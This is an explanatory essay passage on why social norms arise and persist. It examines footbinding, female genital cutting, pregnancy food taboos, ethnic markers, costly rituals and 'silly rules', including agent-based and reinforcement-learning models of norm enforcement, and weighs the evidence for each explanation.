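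### Rules that people design for themselves

Manvir Singh, Richard Wrangham and Luke Glowacki proposed in 2017 that rules largely reflect what people try to enforce for their own benefit. When parties want different rules, the result depends on how much power each has to enforce its wishes.

| Rule | Each herder gets | Each chief gets | Village total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may graze at any time | 3 | 3 | 36 |
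| Everyone takes turns | 5 | 5 | 60 |
| Chiefs reserve the best land | 3.5 | 10 | 55 |

Everyone would do better under either new rule than with unrestricted grazing, so the village has good reason to adopt one. The herders will choose to take turns if they can outvote or overpower the chiefs, but the chiefs will reserve the best land if they hold the power. Either rule benefits the village and can arise without competition from other villages, though the chiefs' rule also reflects their bargaining power. If villages did compete and their success depended on total benefit, selection would favour taking turns.

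Smith describes a case from Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, were overexploiting their fishing grounds. After about a decade of trial and error, they settled on a system of fishing rights that benefited them all and made cheating easy to detect. They did not copy it from a more successful village, and no rival group forced them to adopt it. Ostrom also studied water users in California who devised rules for managing groundwater, which neighbouring districts later adapted. People can therefore design a rule in one place, and group selection can then spread it through imitation.

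Much of the recent debate concerns a 2016 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* by Peter Richerson and colleagues, who argued that cultural group selection is essential to explaining human cooperation. Max Krasnow and Andrew Delton replied that the article offered no evidence that the process explains anything. Olivier Morin objected that the term covers several different processes. Peter Turchin and Thomas Currie were more sympathetic, but wanted researchers to test the theory's predictions against real-world data. Singh, Glowacki and Wrangham argued that self-interested people create and modify rules that benefit their groups, an argument they made at greater length in 2017.

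Smith accepts that cultural groups compete and that more cooperative groups often win. He objects to the claim that groups first arrive at different norms by chance and then have trouble changing them. He cites a survey of 60 societies in which people everywhere considered much the same things good, including bravery, returning favours and helping one's family and group. If punishment can stabilise any norm, one might expect more variety. He admits that competition may already have eliminated groups with worse norms, which would leave the same pattern. Norms that harm the groups that hold them are a problem for both accounts.

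The self-interest account works best when people can see what a rule does. Fishers notice when their catches shrink, and a chief knows who is grazing on his land. But people cannot design a rule for a benefit that nobody has noticed. Competition between groups can still favour such a rule if the rule affects which groups prosper. The self-interest account must also explain how people first came to accept the procedures they use to bargain, such as abiding by a vote or obeying an elder's judgement.

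### How to tell the explanations apart

A useful rule fits either explanation, so researchers need to know how it arose and spread. The table lists what they would expect to find if each process were the main influence.

| Evidence | Competition between groups | Self-interested design |
|---|---|---|
| When a rule spreads | Groups with the rule expand, attract members or find imitators | Groups often adopt it independently when conditions change |
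| Who benefits | The group as a whole, even if no faction wanted the rule | Especially those with the power to enforce it |
| After power shifts within a group | The rule stays unless it affects how the group fares against others | The rule changes to suit whoever has gained power |
| Benefits that nobody recognises | Selection can favour them | Nobody can aim for them |

The best evidence would come from following many groups over time. Suppose the number of villages that require residents to help repair canals rises from 20 to 50 out of 100 over a century. Historians would need to know how many of the additional 30 replaced villages without the rule, how many copied a richer neighbour and how many devised the rule themselves, because the final count would be the same in each case.

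Studying what happens when competition stops, as in a long peace, could distinguish between two versions of cultural group selection and show whether people keep costly institutions for reasons of their own. In the version based on punishment, a useful norm should remain stable in peacetime because people still enforce it. Turchin and others instead argue that war preserves costly institutions that would otherwise decline.

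According to Handley and Mathew, the most direct support so far for cultural group selection is a study in which more competition between firms increased cooperation within them. But Smith cites experiments in which people cooperated more or less depending on whether they were competing within their group or against another one, so the employees may have worked together more because their jobs were at risk. If selection was responsible, much of the increase should have come from uncooperative firms closing or copying more successful ones. A response to the threat should have raised cooperation within the same firms even when none closed and they had no successful rival to copy.

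## Why harmful norms persist

Competition between groups removes harmful norms slowly, if at all. In the earlier calculation, a norm that fully protected groups from a 10 per cent chance of breaking up took about 1,000 years to spread. Most harmful norms make less difference to a group's survival than that. Under the same assumptions, if a norm raises a group's chance of breaking up in each generation from 10 to 12 per cent, the share of groups with the norm will take nearly 5,000 years to fall from nine tenths to one tenth. If every group in a region has the norm, competition between them cannot remove it.

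This explains why harmful norms can survive, but not why people keep following them. The reason matters to anyone who wants to end a norm, because the remedy depends on it.

| Why people keep the norm | Example | What might end it |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who stops alone is worse off | A girl whose family doesn't bind her feet can't find a husband | Many families stopping together |
| It suited conditions that have changed | People eat less in pregnancy to keep babies small, though they now have surgeons nearby | Evidence that conditions have changed |
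| It serves people with the power to enforce it | Chiefs reserve the best land | A shift in power |
| People copy it for reasons unrelated to welfare | A painful fashion spreads from the court | A loss of prestige |

A norm can last for several of these reasons, or for different reasons at different times.

### Footbinding

When a Chinese girl was about six to eight, her family bent her four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole towards the heel and kept the foot tightly bandaged day and night. The foot ended up about four inches long. Footbinding was extremely painful for years and left women largely housebound, and by one estimate it killed a tenth of girls. The political scientist Gerry Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, asked how the custom could last a thousand years and then end in a single generation.

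Mackie traces footbinding to the power of an emperor who had thousands of wives and concubines and wanted to be sure that he was the father of their children. Women who could hardly walk were easier to guard. Families who hoped to place a daughter at court bound her feet, and families of the next rank down copied them so that their own daughters could marry upwards. Small feet became a sign of a good family, so families competed to make them smaller. By 1835, between 50 and 80 per cent of women had bound feet, depending on the locality. The written record supports the spread from the palace better than the emperor's motive, which Mackie largely inferred.

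Mackie compares the later history of footbinding to a theatre audience. The tallest people sit in the front row and stand up to see better, so everyone behind them has to stand too. When the tall people leave, the rest keep standing, because anyone who sits down alone will see nothing. In the same way, ordinary families kept binding feet long after the conditions at court had stopped mattering to them, because men expected a respectable wife to have bound feet.

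The Manchu emperors tried to ban footbinding in 1665 and failed. In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Families that joined could therefore expect to find husbands for their daughters among other members' sons. Larger societies followed in the 1890s, and one eventually had 300,000 members. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the share of females with bound feet fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and zero in 1919. The last figure presumably refers to girls young enough to be newly bound.

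The anthropologist Hill Gates gave a different explanation. The women she surveyed rarely remembered any campaign against footbinding. The custom was more common where girls could do useful work sitting down, such as spinning and weaving, and she argued that it declined when factory cloth made that work less valuable. Mackie replied that the campaigns could have influenced villagers indirectly, through the example of the elite. Both explanations allow for a rapid end to footbinding. But if Gates is right about the countryside, the pledges that inspired later programmes may have mattered mainly in cities.

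### Genital cutting as a marriage convention

Female genital cutting means removing or injuring any part of a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons. It has no known health benefits and can cause severe pain, infection, infertility and death in childbirth. In infibulation, the most severe form, the cutter also closes the wound so that it heals with only a small opening.

Mackie argued that infibulation persists for the same reason footbinding did. Women carry it out and defend it, usually as necessary for marriage and family honour. He cites a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students, in which about 60 per cent of both sexes wanted to abolish genital cutting, yet 66 per cent of the women and half of the men planned to have it done to their daughters. One would expect this gap if people privately rejected the norm but stood to lose too much by breaking it alone.

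Mackie also describes the "belief trap", a false belief that people dare not test. Some groups in Nigeria believe that a baby will die if its head touches the clitoris during birth, and no mother wants to take that risk. Where nearly every woman has undergone infibulation, women also have nothing to compare their own health with. Sudanese women told one interviewer that urinating was "normal" for them, but said when asked that it took about 15 minutes.

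*Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, a manuscript by Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, puts the marriage argument in a simple mathematical form. Families meet at random to arrange marriages, and a marriage succeeds only if both families cut their daughters or neither does. Each family gains *b* from a successful marriage and loses *c* if it cuts. If a share *x* of families cut, a family that cuts can expect *bx* − *c*, and one that does not can expect *b*(1 − *x*). A family therefore does better by cutting if *x* is greater than (*b* + *c*)/(2*b*). With *b* = 10 and *c* = 4, the threshold is 70 per cent.

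| Share of families that cut | Payoff from cutting | Payoff from not cutting |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 0 |
| 80% | 4 | 2 |
| 70% | 3 | 3 |
| 50% | 1 | 5 |
| 0% | −4 | 10 |

Everyone would be better off if nobody cut, but a family that stops alone gets nothing. If just over 30 per cent of families stop together, however, the others will gain by following them. Health education can lower this share. If families come to see the cost of cutting as 6 instead of 4, just over 20 per cent is enough.

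In 1998 Mackie learned that villages in Senegal had devised their own pledges without knowing of his article. He reported that the pledge had succeeded in Malicounda, one of these villages, and that the idea was spreading to others. Development agencies began to spend millions of dollars a year on programmes that gather families for a public declaration, hoping this will take a community past the threshold.

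### The test in Sudan

If female genital cutting is a social coordination norm, either nearly all families in a community should cut their daughters or hardly any should. Efferson, Vogt and colleagues tested this prediction in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira (*Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*, 2015).

Parents may not answer honestly when officials ask about cutting, so the researchers looked for henna on girls' feet. Families in Gezira put henna on a girl's feet when they have her cut, and almost never at any other time in her childhood. Traces stay on her toenails for several weeks. In the summer of 2013, photographers took pictures of the feet of about 2,300 girls starting primary school. During a routine medical examination, doctors also asked each girl whether and when she had been "purified", the local word for being cut.

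In one community, the estimated cutting rate was 100 per cent. Rates in the other 44 were spread between the extremes, with no gap separating communities that cut from those that did not. The researchers compared three statistical models using a score that rewards good fit and penalises complexity, where lower is better. A model in which all communities had the same rate scored 434, one with two types of community scored 320, and one in which each community had its own rate scored 270. Differences of this size leave practically no support for the first two.

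A community might look mixed because it contains two sets of families who marry only among themselves, one that cuts and one that does not. Efferson and colleagues extended the model to let families sort themselves in this way, and it still predicted cutting rates near 0 or 100 per cent. They also gave 2,260 adults an implicit association test, which measured how readily they connected pictures of cut and uncut girls with positive or negative words. Two opposing norms should have produced two clusters of scores, but the scores formed a single cluster centred close to neutral. The test did seem to measure something relevant, since people in communities with more cutting tended to have more favourable associations with it.

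The henna method would miss girls whose families had them cut after they started school. The researchers say that families in Gezira usually have girls cut before then, but if many waited, a community where every family eventually had its daughters cut would appear mixed. This problem doesn't affect the test of attitudes, which led to the same conclusion.

### Mixed communities and programmes to end cutting

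The Sudanese results rule out the simple model, in which all families have the same amount to gain and lose, but families may still respond to what others do. In *Persistent norms and tipping points*, Novak analysed data on 7,500 women in Burkina Faso and argued that families differ in how many others must stop before they will stop too.

Suppose 40 of the 100 families in a village will cut their daughters whatever others do, perhaps because they believe their religion requires it. Another 30 will never cut, and the last 30 will cut only if at least half of the other families do. The village's cutting rate can stay at 70 per cent, if the last 30 families cut, or at 40 per cent, if they don't. Neither rate is near 0 or 100 per cent, even though 30 families base their decision on what others do. If the mix of families varies from village to village, the rates could look similar to those in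 Gezira.

A public declaration by the 30 families who never cut would achieve nothing in this village. Even if it persuaded all the undecided families, 40 others would go on cutting. Sonja Vogt, one of the researchers in Sudan, similarly told the University of Zurich that a declaration may simply gather people who were already inclined to stop. But the Sudanese study cannot show that declarations fail because, as Charles Efferson told the journalist Rasha Dewedar, it did not compare any programmes.

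Other evidence on social pressure is mixed. *Analysing Normative Influences on the Prevalence of Female Genital Mutilation/Cutting* uses surveys from Senegal and concludes that social norms sustain the practice. But its measures of norms include whether a girl's mother supports cutting and how many women in the community have undergone it. These measures would predict a girl's risk even if each family acted only on its own beliefs, as long as neighbours tended to share those beliefs.

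*Community gender systems and a daughter's risk of female genital mutilation/cutting* found that in Egypt, a mother's opposition to cutting protected her daughter more if the community also opposed it. This is better evidence that other people's views affect whether a girl is cut, because it concerns whether mothers can act on their own views. But it is weak evidence of a tipping point. The mother's opinion had no detectable effect only where community opposition was extremely low, and just one community in the sample was in that range.

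People may also conform for reasons that have little to do with finding a husband and that a pledge about marriage would not address. *A Spatial Analysis of the Prevalence of Female Genital Mutilation/Cutting* describes work in Senegambia by Bettina Shell-Duncan and colleagues, who suggested that cutting shows other women that a girl has learned to respect authority. *The role of older women in contesting norms* lists ethnic identity, religion and modesty among the other concerns.

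In *Social clustering of preference for female genital mutilation/cutting in south-central Ethiopia*, Myers, Gurmu and colleagues (2025) studied how support for cutting spreads. They surveyed 5,163 Arsi Oromo adults in nine neighbouring areas and asked roughly half of them whom they chatted with, respected, could borrow money from and would consult about preparing a daughter for marriage. Only 6.3 per cent wanted cutting for a daughter or daughter-in-law, though the share ranged from 1.4 to 12.1 per cent across areas. Supporters tended to be connected to other supporters through chatting, respect and borrowing, but the researchers found no clear evidence of this in the networks for marriage advice.

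Cutting is illegal in Ethiopia, so some people probably hid their views. A 2016 survey of the same population, using indirect questions, had put support at 22 per cent. Mackie's model also predicts low support everywhere once a community has passed the threshold. The Ethiopian results are therefore better evidence about why some people still favour cutting than about what maintained it when it was a condition of marriage. Myers and colleagues also surveyed people only once, and they acknowledge that their data cannot separate people influencing their friends from people choosing friends who already agree with them.

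If private beliefs matter as much as coordination, programmes might do better to change what people want. Kudo compared Burkina Faso with Mali and suspects that changing preferences explain most of the decline in cutting. *The Seduction of Applied Conformity*, a presentation by Efferson, Vogt and Fehr, describes how Vogt and colleagues tested a way of changing attitudes in Sudan. They made four 90-minute films about an extended family. One left cutting out of the story. In the others, relatives argued about health, religion and femininity, about a daughter's marriage prospects, or about all of these.

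The larger of two experiments assigned the films at random across 122 communities and tested 7,729 people. A week later, people assigned the film with both sets of arguments were about 0.11 points more favourable to uncut girls than the comparison group, on a scale from −2 to 2. The effects of the other two films were smaller and less certain. The experiment shows that a story about a local disagreement can change attitudes a little, but it did not measure whether families cut fewer girls.

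### Pregnancy taboos on nutritious foods

The Fijian taboos on toxic fish protect mothers and babies, but other pregnancy taboos forbid nutritious foods. Maggiulli, Rufo and colleagues (2022), in *Food taboos during pregnancy*, combined 32 studies from around the world and found taboos on many such foods, including eggs, milk, fish, lentils, nuts, kale and oranges. In farming societies, people often said these foods would make the baby too big and the birth difficult. Foragers and other non-farming peoples mostly avoided wild animals, and gave this reason for only one item, "too much meat".

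Maggiulli and colleagues suggest that the farmers' fear reflects a real danger. Farmers eat far more starch and sugar than foragers do, which may produce larger babies and so more obstructed labours, in which the baby cannot pass through the pelvis. The researchers acknowledge that they thought of this explanation after seeing the pattern. They also left out any taboo for which the original study gave no reason, and they compared people's reasons for the taboos, not the taboos' effects on health.

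Maggiulli, Ranaivoarisoa and colleagues (2025) later tested the idea in Madagascar. Their paper, *Antenatal Food Avoidances in Madagascar Suggest an Evolutionary Link Between Subsistence Patterns*, analysed interviews with 299 women from farming and fishing households. A third of the women avoided no foods during pregnancy. The others reported 377 taboos and explained 74 per cent of them by the fear of a big baby or a difficult delivery. This reason was especially common among farmers, as the idea predicts.

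The birth weights fit less well, because farmers' babies were no heavier than fishers' babies, although the researchers had to rely on what mothers remembered. Only about 8 per cent of all the babies weighed more than 3.9 kilograms, while 11 per cent weighed less than 2.5, which doctors consider too low. Obstructed labour kills women in Madagascar, especially in rural areas, so the fear is reasonable. But a rule that made babies smaller would also put more of them at risk from low birth weight.

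*Food taboo practices among pregnant women in Deder town, Eastern Ethiopia, 2024* (Tofik, Gobena and colleagues, 2025) reports that 56 per cent of the 418 women surveyed avoided at least one food because of a taboo, most often fruit. About half of the women ate no extra meals during pregnancy, and half of those said they feared having a big baby. The women were still pregnant when surveyed, so the study could not measure how their babies fared, and the harm remains a reasonable inference from what the women gave up.

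These studies leave no basis for presuming that an unfamiliar pregnancy taboo is protective. A taboo could also have changed from helpful to harmful. Where nobody could perform a Caesarean section, eating less might have saved a mother's life by making her baby smaller, but she gains much less from going hungry once there is a hospital nearby.

### Edgerton's case against assuming that customs are adaptive

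In *Sick Societies* (1992), the anthropologist Robert Edgerton complained that many of his colleagues assumed a lasting custom must do some good, and looked for a hidden benefit whenever one seemed cruel or wasteful. He thought that people in small societies were no better than anyone else at foreseeing the results of their customs, and that they rarely reviewed them. He called a practice maladaptive if it endangered a population's survival, caused enough discontent to threaten the society, or damaged people's health so badly that they could not meet their own needs.

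One of Edgerton's examples was the Aboriginal people of Tasmania, who had very few kinds of tools and had stopped eating fish, although fish were plentiful around the island. Some archaeologists see giving up fish as a serious loss, while others argue that seals and seabirds provided more fat for the same effort. Calling a custom harmful therefore requires as much evidence as calling it useful. Edgerton also chose cases that supported his argument, and critics say Henrich did the same for the opposite side, so neither collection shows how common harmful customs are.

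### How to test a claim of function

A claim that a norm has an adaptive function needs evidence of four things. The table applies these requirements to the idea that the Malagasy taboos exist because they prevent obstructed labour.

| Requirement | What it would mean in Madagascar | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A measured benefit | Mothers and babies do better if the mother keeps the taboos | None |
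| A comparison with groups that lack the norm | Similar farming villages without the taboos have more deaths in childbirth | None |
| A mechanism by which the benefit sustains the norm | People copy families whose births go well, or advisers learn from bad births | Women learn the taboos from elders, birth attendants and hospital staff, but it is unknown whether results affect the advice |
| A prediction that could have failed | Farmers should fear big babies more than fishers do | Confirmed, but it concerns people's fears and not their health |

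An estimate of a norm's benefit has to count all of its effects. If the taboos prevented five deaths from obstructed labour in every thousand births but caused eight from low birth weight, a study that counted only obstructed labours would make a harmful rule look useful.

A norm can create the problem it seems to solve. In nineteenth-century China, a woman with bound feet had better marriage prospects than a neighbour with unbound feet. But women in countries without footbinding also married, so unbound feet were a disadvantage only because of the custom. Comparing neighbours who follow a norm with neighbours who break it will often miss this, which is why comparing groups matters.

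Punishment can stabilise almost any rule, so even a norm with a real benefit may persist for another reason. One way to find out is to check whether the norm weakens when the benefit disappears. If Malagasy women keep the taboos because they prevent deaths from obstructed labour, the taboos should weaken over time in districts that gain a surgeon. If they don't, something else is probably maintaining them, such as the disapproval of older relatives.

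## Rules that have no direct effect on anyone's welfare

Groups enforce many rules that seem to do nobody any material good or harm, such as rules about what colour to wear at a funeral, which hand to use for certain tasks and which words to avoid in polite company. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call a rule "important" if one person's obedience gives someone else a direct material benefit, and "silly" if it does not. A speed limit is important in this sense because drivers who keep to it make other people safer. A rule that women must cover their heads in public is silly because obeying it gives nobody else such a benefit, although people may take offence and punish a woman who leaves her head bare. The researchers stress that such rules are not silly to the people who follow them, who may consider them sacred.

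Punishment can keep any rule in place, and people who cannot tell which of their customs protect them have some reason to keep them all. Silly rules could therefore survive without benefiting anyone. But some researchers think these rules have indirect benefits. The rules may help people recognise who shares their norms, show who is committed to the group, or reveal how well the group enforces its important rules.

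### Markers of shared norms

Neighbouring ethnic groups often differ in dress, dialect and other visible traits that seem arbitrary. In *Shared Norms and the Evolution of Ethnic Markers*, McElreath, Boyd and Richerson (2003) argue that these differences help people find partners who share their less visible norms. For example, two families arranging a marriage will get on better if they agree about inheritance, but neither can see in advance what the other believes.

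In one model, people meet in pairs and do better if they hold the same belief about how to behave. They can't see each other's beliefs, but they can see a marker, such as a style of hat, and they tend to choose partners whose marker matches their own. They also copy people who do well.

A marker that says nothing about beliefs can become informative when groups mix. Suppose that in one village 90 per cent of people wear red hats and 90 per cent think the eldest son should inherit everything. In the next village only 10 per cent wear red hats and 10 per cent favour the eldest son, while the rest wear blue hats and think all children should share. Within each village, hats and beliefs are unrelated. If the two villages, which are the same size, then mix completely, the population looks like this:

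| | Eldest son inherits | All children share |
|---|---|---|
| **Red hat** | 41% | 9% |
| **Blue hat** | 9% | 41% |

A hat now predicts its wearer's belief 82 per cent of the time. Suppose a meeting is worth 1.5 to each partner if they agree and 1 if they don't. Among people in red hats who deal only with each other, those who favour the eldest son will average 1.41 per meeting, and those who think all children should share will average 1.09. People will copy the first group more often, which strengthens the link between hat and belief.

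Small initial differences can start this process. In one of McElreath and colleagues' simulations, 55 per cent of one population and 45 per cent of the other began with a particular behaviour. The populations ended up with different behaviours and different markers, even though the same marker had been more common in both at the start. The process fails if people too often learn their marker from one person and their behaviour from another, or if they cannot choose their partners selectively enough.

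Markers can help people coordinate, but they cannot sustain altruism in the same way. If people in red hats made sacrifices to help one another, someone who put on a red hat and never helped would do best. A person who only wants to coordinate gains nothing from wearing a false marker, because it would pair her with people who do things differently. But where punishment already makes cooperation worthwhile, a marker can help people find others who cooperate under the same rules.

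The model predicts that markers are more closely tied to norms near a border between groups than deep inside their territories. McElreath and colleagues mention archaeological evidence of stronger differences at borders around Lake Baringo in Kenya, but consider it inadequate to test the prediction. Their explanation applies best to visible traits that differ between neighbours. It does not explain rules about private behaviour, or why groups punish people who wear the wrong hat. In the model, people who wear the wrong hat end up with worse partners, so nobody needs to punish them.

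### Costly rituals as evidence of commitment

According to the costly signalling theory of religion, demanding rules, such as fasting for a month or giving up all private property, help groups cooperate by keeping out people who are not committed. A rule about wearing a hat would do this less well because it is much easier to follow.

Suppose that anyone who joins a commune gains 5 from the other members' work. Its fasts and rituals are a burden of 2 to a believer, who finds them meaningful, and of 6 to someone who only wants free meals. The believer comes out 3 ahead by joining, while the freeloader would lose 1 and so stays away. The rituals need not produce anything to separate the two, but they must be harder on the uncommitted. If they were a burden of 4 to everyone, both people would join.

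In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) tested the theory with historical data on 83 nineteenth-century American communes. Communes are a suitable test because they fail unless their members work for one another. The researchers counted the constraints and rituals each commune imposed. Religious communes that demanded more of their members tended to last longer, but in secular communes the number of demands made no clear difference.

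This correlation has other possible explanations. A commune whose members were already devoted could have demanded more of them, and one that lasted for decades had more time to add rules. In *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006) analysed 454 modern American communes and found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival once they allowed for other factors. A commune's population, age and land ownership did affect its survival. The study tested religion rather than demanding rules, so it does not refute Sosis and Bressler, but it shows that a simple comparison of religious and secular communes could mislead.

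In *The evolution of costly displays*, Henrich suggests that demanding rituals also help beliefs spread. A preacher can easily say that the gods protect the faithful, but he is more convincing if he walks over hot coals. Henrich calls such actions credibility-enhancing displays, because a person would be unlikely to perform them without holding the belief. Children who watch adults make sacrifices for a belief are more likely to adopt it and may later make the same sacrifices themselves, so belief and ritual can maintain each other.

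The data on communes cannot distinguish between these two accounts, since the same fast could both deter a freeloader and convince a child of the group's beliefs. Henrich's account also applies to false and harmful beliefs, because walking over hot coals is good evidence that a man believes in his gods but not that they exist.

### The arrows of the Awá

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate silly rules with the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in the Brazilian Amazon. They draw on *Ontology of the self and material culture* (González Ruibal, Hernando and Politis, 2010), which notes that the Awá kept making arrows even as shotguns spread and many of their other traditional crafts disappeared.

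Awá men spend four hours a day or more making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow over a grill and keep finished arrows warm in smoke. Smoking may make the shaft harder and straighter, but it seems unnecessary for the feathers. Men also carry far more arrows than they need. On nine foraging trips in one season, they took 402 arrows and used nine of them, because they shot most of their game with guns.

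The Awá mock the one man who makes his arrows differently, which suggests that their way of making arrows is a norm and not just a habit. His arrows are 2.3 metres long, while other men's are between 1.4 and 1.7 metres. He also decorates them with bright feathers, which otherwise only women work with, making ornaments for men to wear in rituals. He is also the only man who does not socialise with the rest of the village.

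Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take this as evidence that the Awá enforce rules about arrows. The case is suggestive, but it concerns only one man. The ethnographers call his arrows "another sign" that he is no longer fully Awá, so the villagers may have avoided him for other reasons and mocked his arrows because he was already an outsider. González Ruibal and colleagues also emphasise the deep relationship between Awá men and their arrows. If the arrows are part of how a man understands himself, he might make them carefully even if nobody enforced a rule.

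### What silly rules reveal about enforcement

A member of a group needs to know whether others will enforce its important rules. If they will, she can safely trade, share and leave her property unguarded. But thefts and broken promises may be rare, and finding out by becoming a victim is painful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules let her find out more safely. In each round of their model:

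1. Each member decides whether to stay in the group. Anyone who leaves receives 0 from then on.
2. Those who stay meet in random pairs, in which one person is the potential victim and the other is a bystander.
3. Some members are punishers, who pay a small cost to signal that they will punish violations, much as in the model of coordinated punishment by Boyd, Gintis and Bowles.
4. An outsider has a chance to break a rule. He obeys it if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise.
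5. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when he obeys and loses 1 when he doesn't. If the rule is silly, the victim gains and loses nothing.

Members do not know how many punishers the group contains. Each keeps a running count of the punishers (α) and non-punishers (β) she has met, with starting values that represent what she believed before. Her estimate of the chance that the next bystander will punish is

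α / (α + β)

If she ignores the cost of signalling, staying benefits her when this chance is above one half. A member who leaves never returns, because she learns nothing outside the group that could change her mind.

How much one encounter changes a member's estimate depends on the size of her counts. If she has counted 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers, she puts the chance of meeting a punisher at 60 per cent, and meeting one more non-punisher lowers it only to 30/51, or 59 per cent. If a rumour has shaken her confidence and reduced her counts to 1.2 and 0.8, her estimate is still 60 per cent, but a single non-punisher lowers it to 1.2/3, or 40 per cent. She may stay a little longer to learn more, but she will leave after meeting a few more non-punishers.

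In the model, silly rules add interactions without replacing the important ones. If a share *d* of all interactions concern silly rules, a member has 1/(1 − *d*) interactions in total for each important one. When *d* is 90 per cent, she sees enforcement tested ten times for each important interaction, and in nine of those tests she would lose nothing as the victim of a violation.

The extra tests make her less likely to misjudge the group. In the table, she starts with counts of 1.2 and 0.8 and stays long enough to make all the observations. The last two columns give the chance that her estimate ends up on the wrong side of one half.

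| Important interactions | Share about silly rules | People observed | Error if 60% are punishers | Error if 40% are punishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 90% | 10 | 17% | 37% |
| 5 | 0% | 5 | 32% | 32% |
| 5 | 90% | 50 | 6% | 10% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that if signalling is free, the disadvantage of not knowing how many punishers there are disappears as *d* approaches 100 per cent, because a member can then learn almost everything about enforcement before she next risks anything.

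### False alarms and real decline

Signalling has a cost, however, so the researchers simulated groups of 100 members, with 1,000 groups for each combination of settings. At the start, 60 per cent of each group were punishers, and members were as confident of this as if they had already counted 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers. These members had nothing useful to learn from silly rules, which only did harm. When each signal cost 0.02, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly, while those with the fewest kept their size.

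A member is the victim in half of her interactions, so she gains 0.1 on average from an important interaction if 60 per cent of members are punishers. If nine silly interactions accompany each important one, a punisher has to signal ten times and loses 0.2 in total, twice what she gains.

The researchers then simulated a false alarm. The share of punishers stayed at 60 per cent, but members' counts dropped to 1.2 and 0.8. When signalling was only a small burden, about 75 per cent of the groups in which *d* was 90 per cent still existed after 250 important interactions per member, and they had about 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules survived less often, and the survivors first lost most of their members.

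In a third set of simulations the decline was real, with only 40 per cent of members being punishers, so people lost on average by staying. Groups with many silly rules mostly collapsed after a few important interactions per member, while groups with fewer took much longer to break up. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count rapid collapse as an advantage because members escape from a group that no longer protects them, but this helps members only if they have somewhere better to go. The model also does not let members respond to the decline by punishing more, as people in a real village might.

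The argument depends even more on the assumption that how strictly people enforce silly rules predicts how strictly they enforce important ones. Suppose that 80 per cent of villagers scold anyone who dresses improperly, but only 40 per cent would confront a thief. A newcomer who sees nine breaches of the dress code for every theft, and who treats them all alike, will put the chance of enforcement at 76 per cent, so she will stay and trust her neighbours when she should leave.

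### Learning agents and the harmless berry

Members of these simulated groups already know how to punish and only need to find out who will do it. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, studied agents that had to learn how to punish. The agents were neural networks that began by acting randomly and learned by trial and error to increase their own rewards. Each population had twelve agents, eight of which took part in each episode.

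The agents moved around a small two-dimensional world and ate berries of many colours, each worth 4 points. One colour was poisonous. A hundred time steps after an agent ate one, every berry it ate was worth only 1 point. Agents could also fire a "punishing beam" at one another. An agent that ate a taboo berry changed colour in the other agents' view but not in its own, and the others could then gain points by punishing it.

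| Target of the beam | Punisher | Target | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that broke a taboo | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Any other agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |

The researchers compared populations with no taboo, populations with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and populations with a further taboo on one harmless berry. Without a taboo, agents never learned to avoid the poison, because it took effect only after they had eaten many other berries and they could not tell which one had harmed them. With a taboo, the penalty came sooner, and agents in both taboo conditions learned to avoid the poison.

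Agents with the additional, silly taboo learned faster and spent less time poisoned. Late in training they even ate fewer taboo berries in total, although they had twice as many to avoid. The researchers compared 15 populations with one taboo and 15 with two across ten periods of training. The populations with two taboos earned significantly more only in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, even after subtracting losses from punishment. The difference in the sixth period did not remain significant after correction for ten comparisons.

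Köster and colleagues attribute the result to practice at punishing. To avoid a taboo berry, an agent has to learn which colour to leave alone, which doesn't help it with other taboos. To punish, it has to chase an offender and aim the beam, and these skills are the same whatever the offender ate. A second taboo creates more offenders early on, so agents become good at punishing sooner. They then promptly and reliably punish agents that eat the poisonous berry, who therefore learn quickly to avoid it.

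The researchers checked this by placing single agents in an empty room with one object. Agents trained with two taboos were quicker to punish an offender and slower to approach the poisonous berry. Among populations with one taboo, those that punished more in early training also spent less time poisoned later, with a correlation of −0.79. With two taboos, the correlation was −0.39, which could be due to chance.

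Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) varied the number of agents, the number of berry colours and the delay before the poison took effect in an earlier version of the paper, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*. The silly taboo tended to help more in crowded worlds and when the poison was harder to trace, but not consistently. It helped most with eight agents, the number in the main experiment. Some populations with one taboo, but none with two, also relapsed into punishing agents that had done nothing wrong.

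A second *useful* taboo might have given the agents just as much practice without wasting effort, but the experiment did not test this. If a useful taboo would have given as much practice, the result supports having more rules to enforce but gives no special reason for some of them to be silly.

### Did silly rules arise for these reasons?

Neither model shows that real silly rules arose because they inform people about enforcement or train them in it. The researchers set the rules in both models, and in the berry experiment they also added a large reward for punishing. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that higher payoffs in a simulation do not justify concluding that silly rules evolved for this reason. An evolutionary explanation would have to show that the benefit to groups outweighs the advantage individuals gain by ignoring such rules. Köster and colleagues suggest that competition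 between groups would favour a general practice of punishing whatever the group forbids, rather than particular silly rules.

They also argue that silly rules are too common to be mere by-products of social learning or markers of group membership, because a society would do better with few of them. But a society does not drop a rule just because it would be better off without it, and competition between groups removes even harmful norms very slowly. A dress code that only slightly inconveniences everyone could last even longer. Silly rules could therefore accumulate because people readily copy others and punish violations, so the number of such rules is weak evidence that they are useful.

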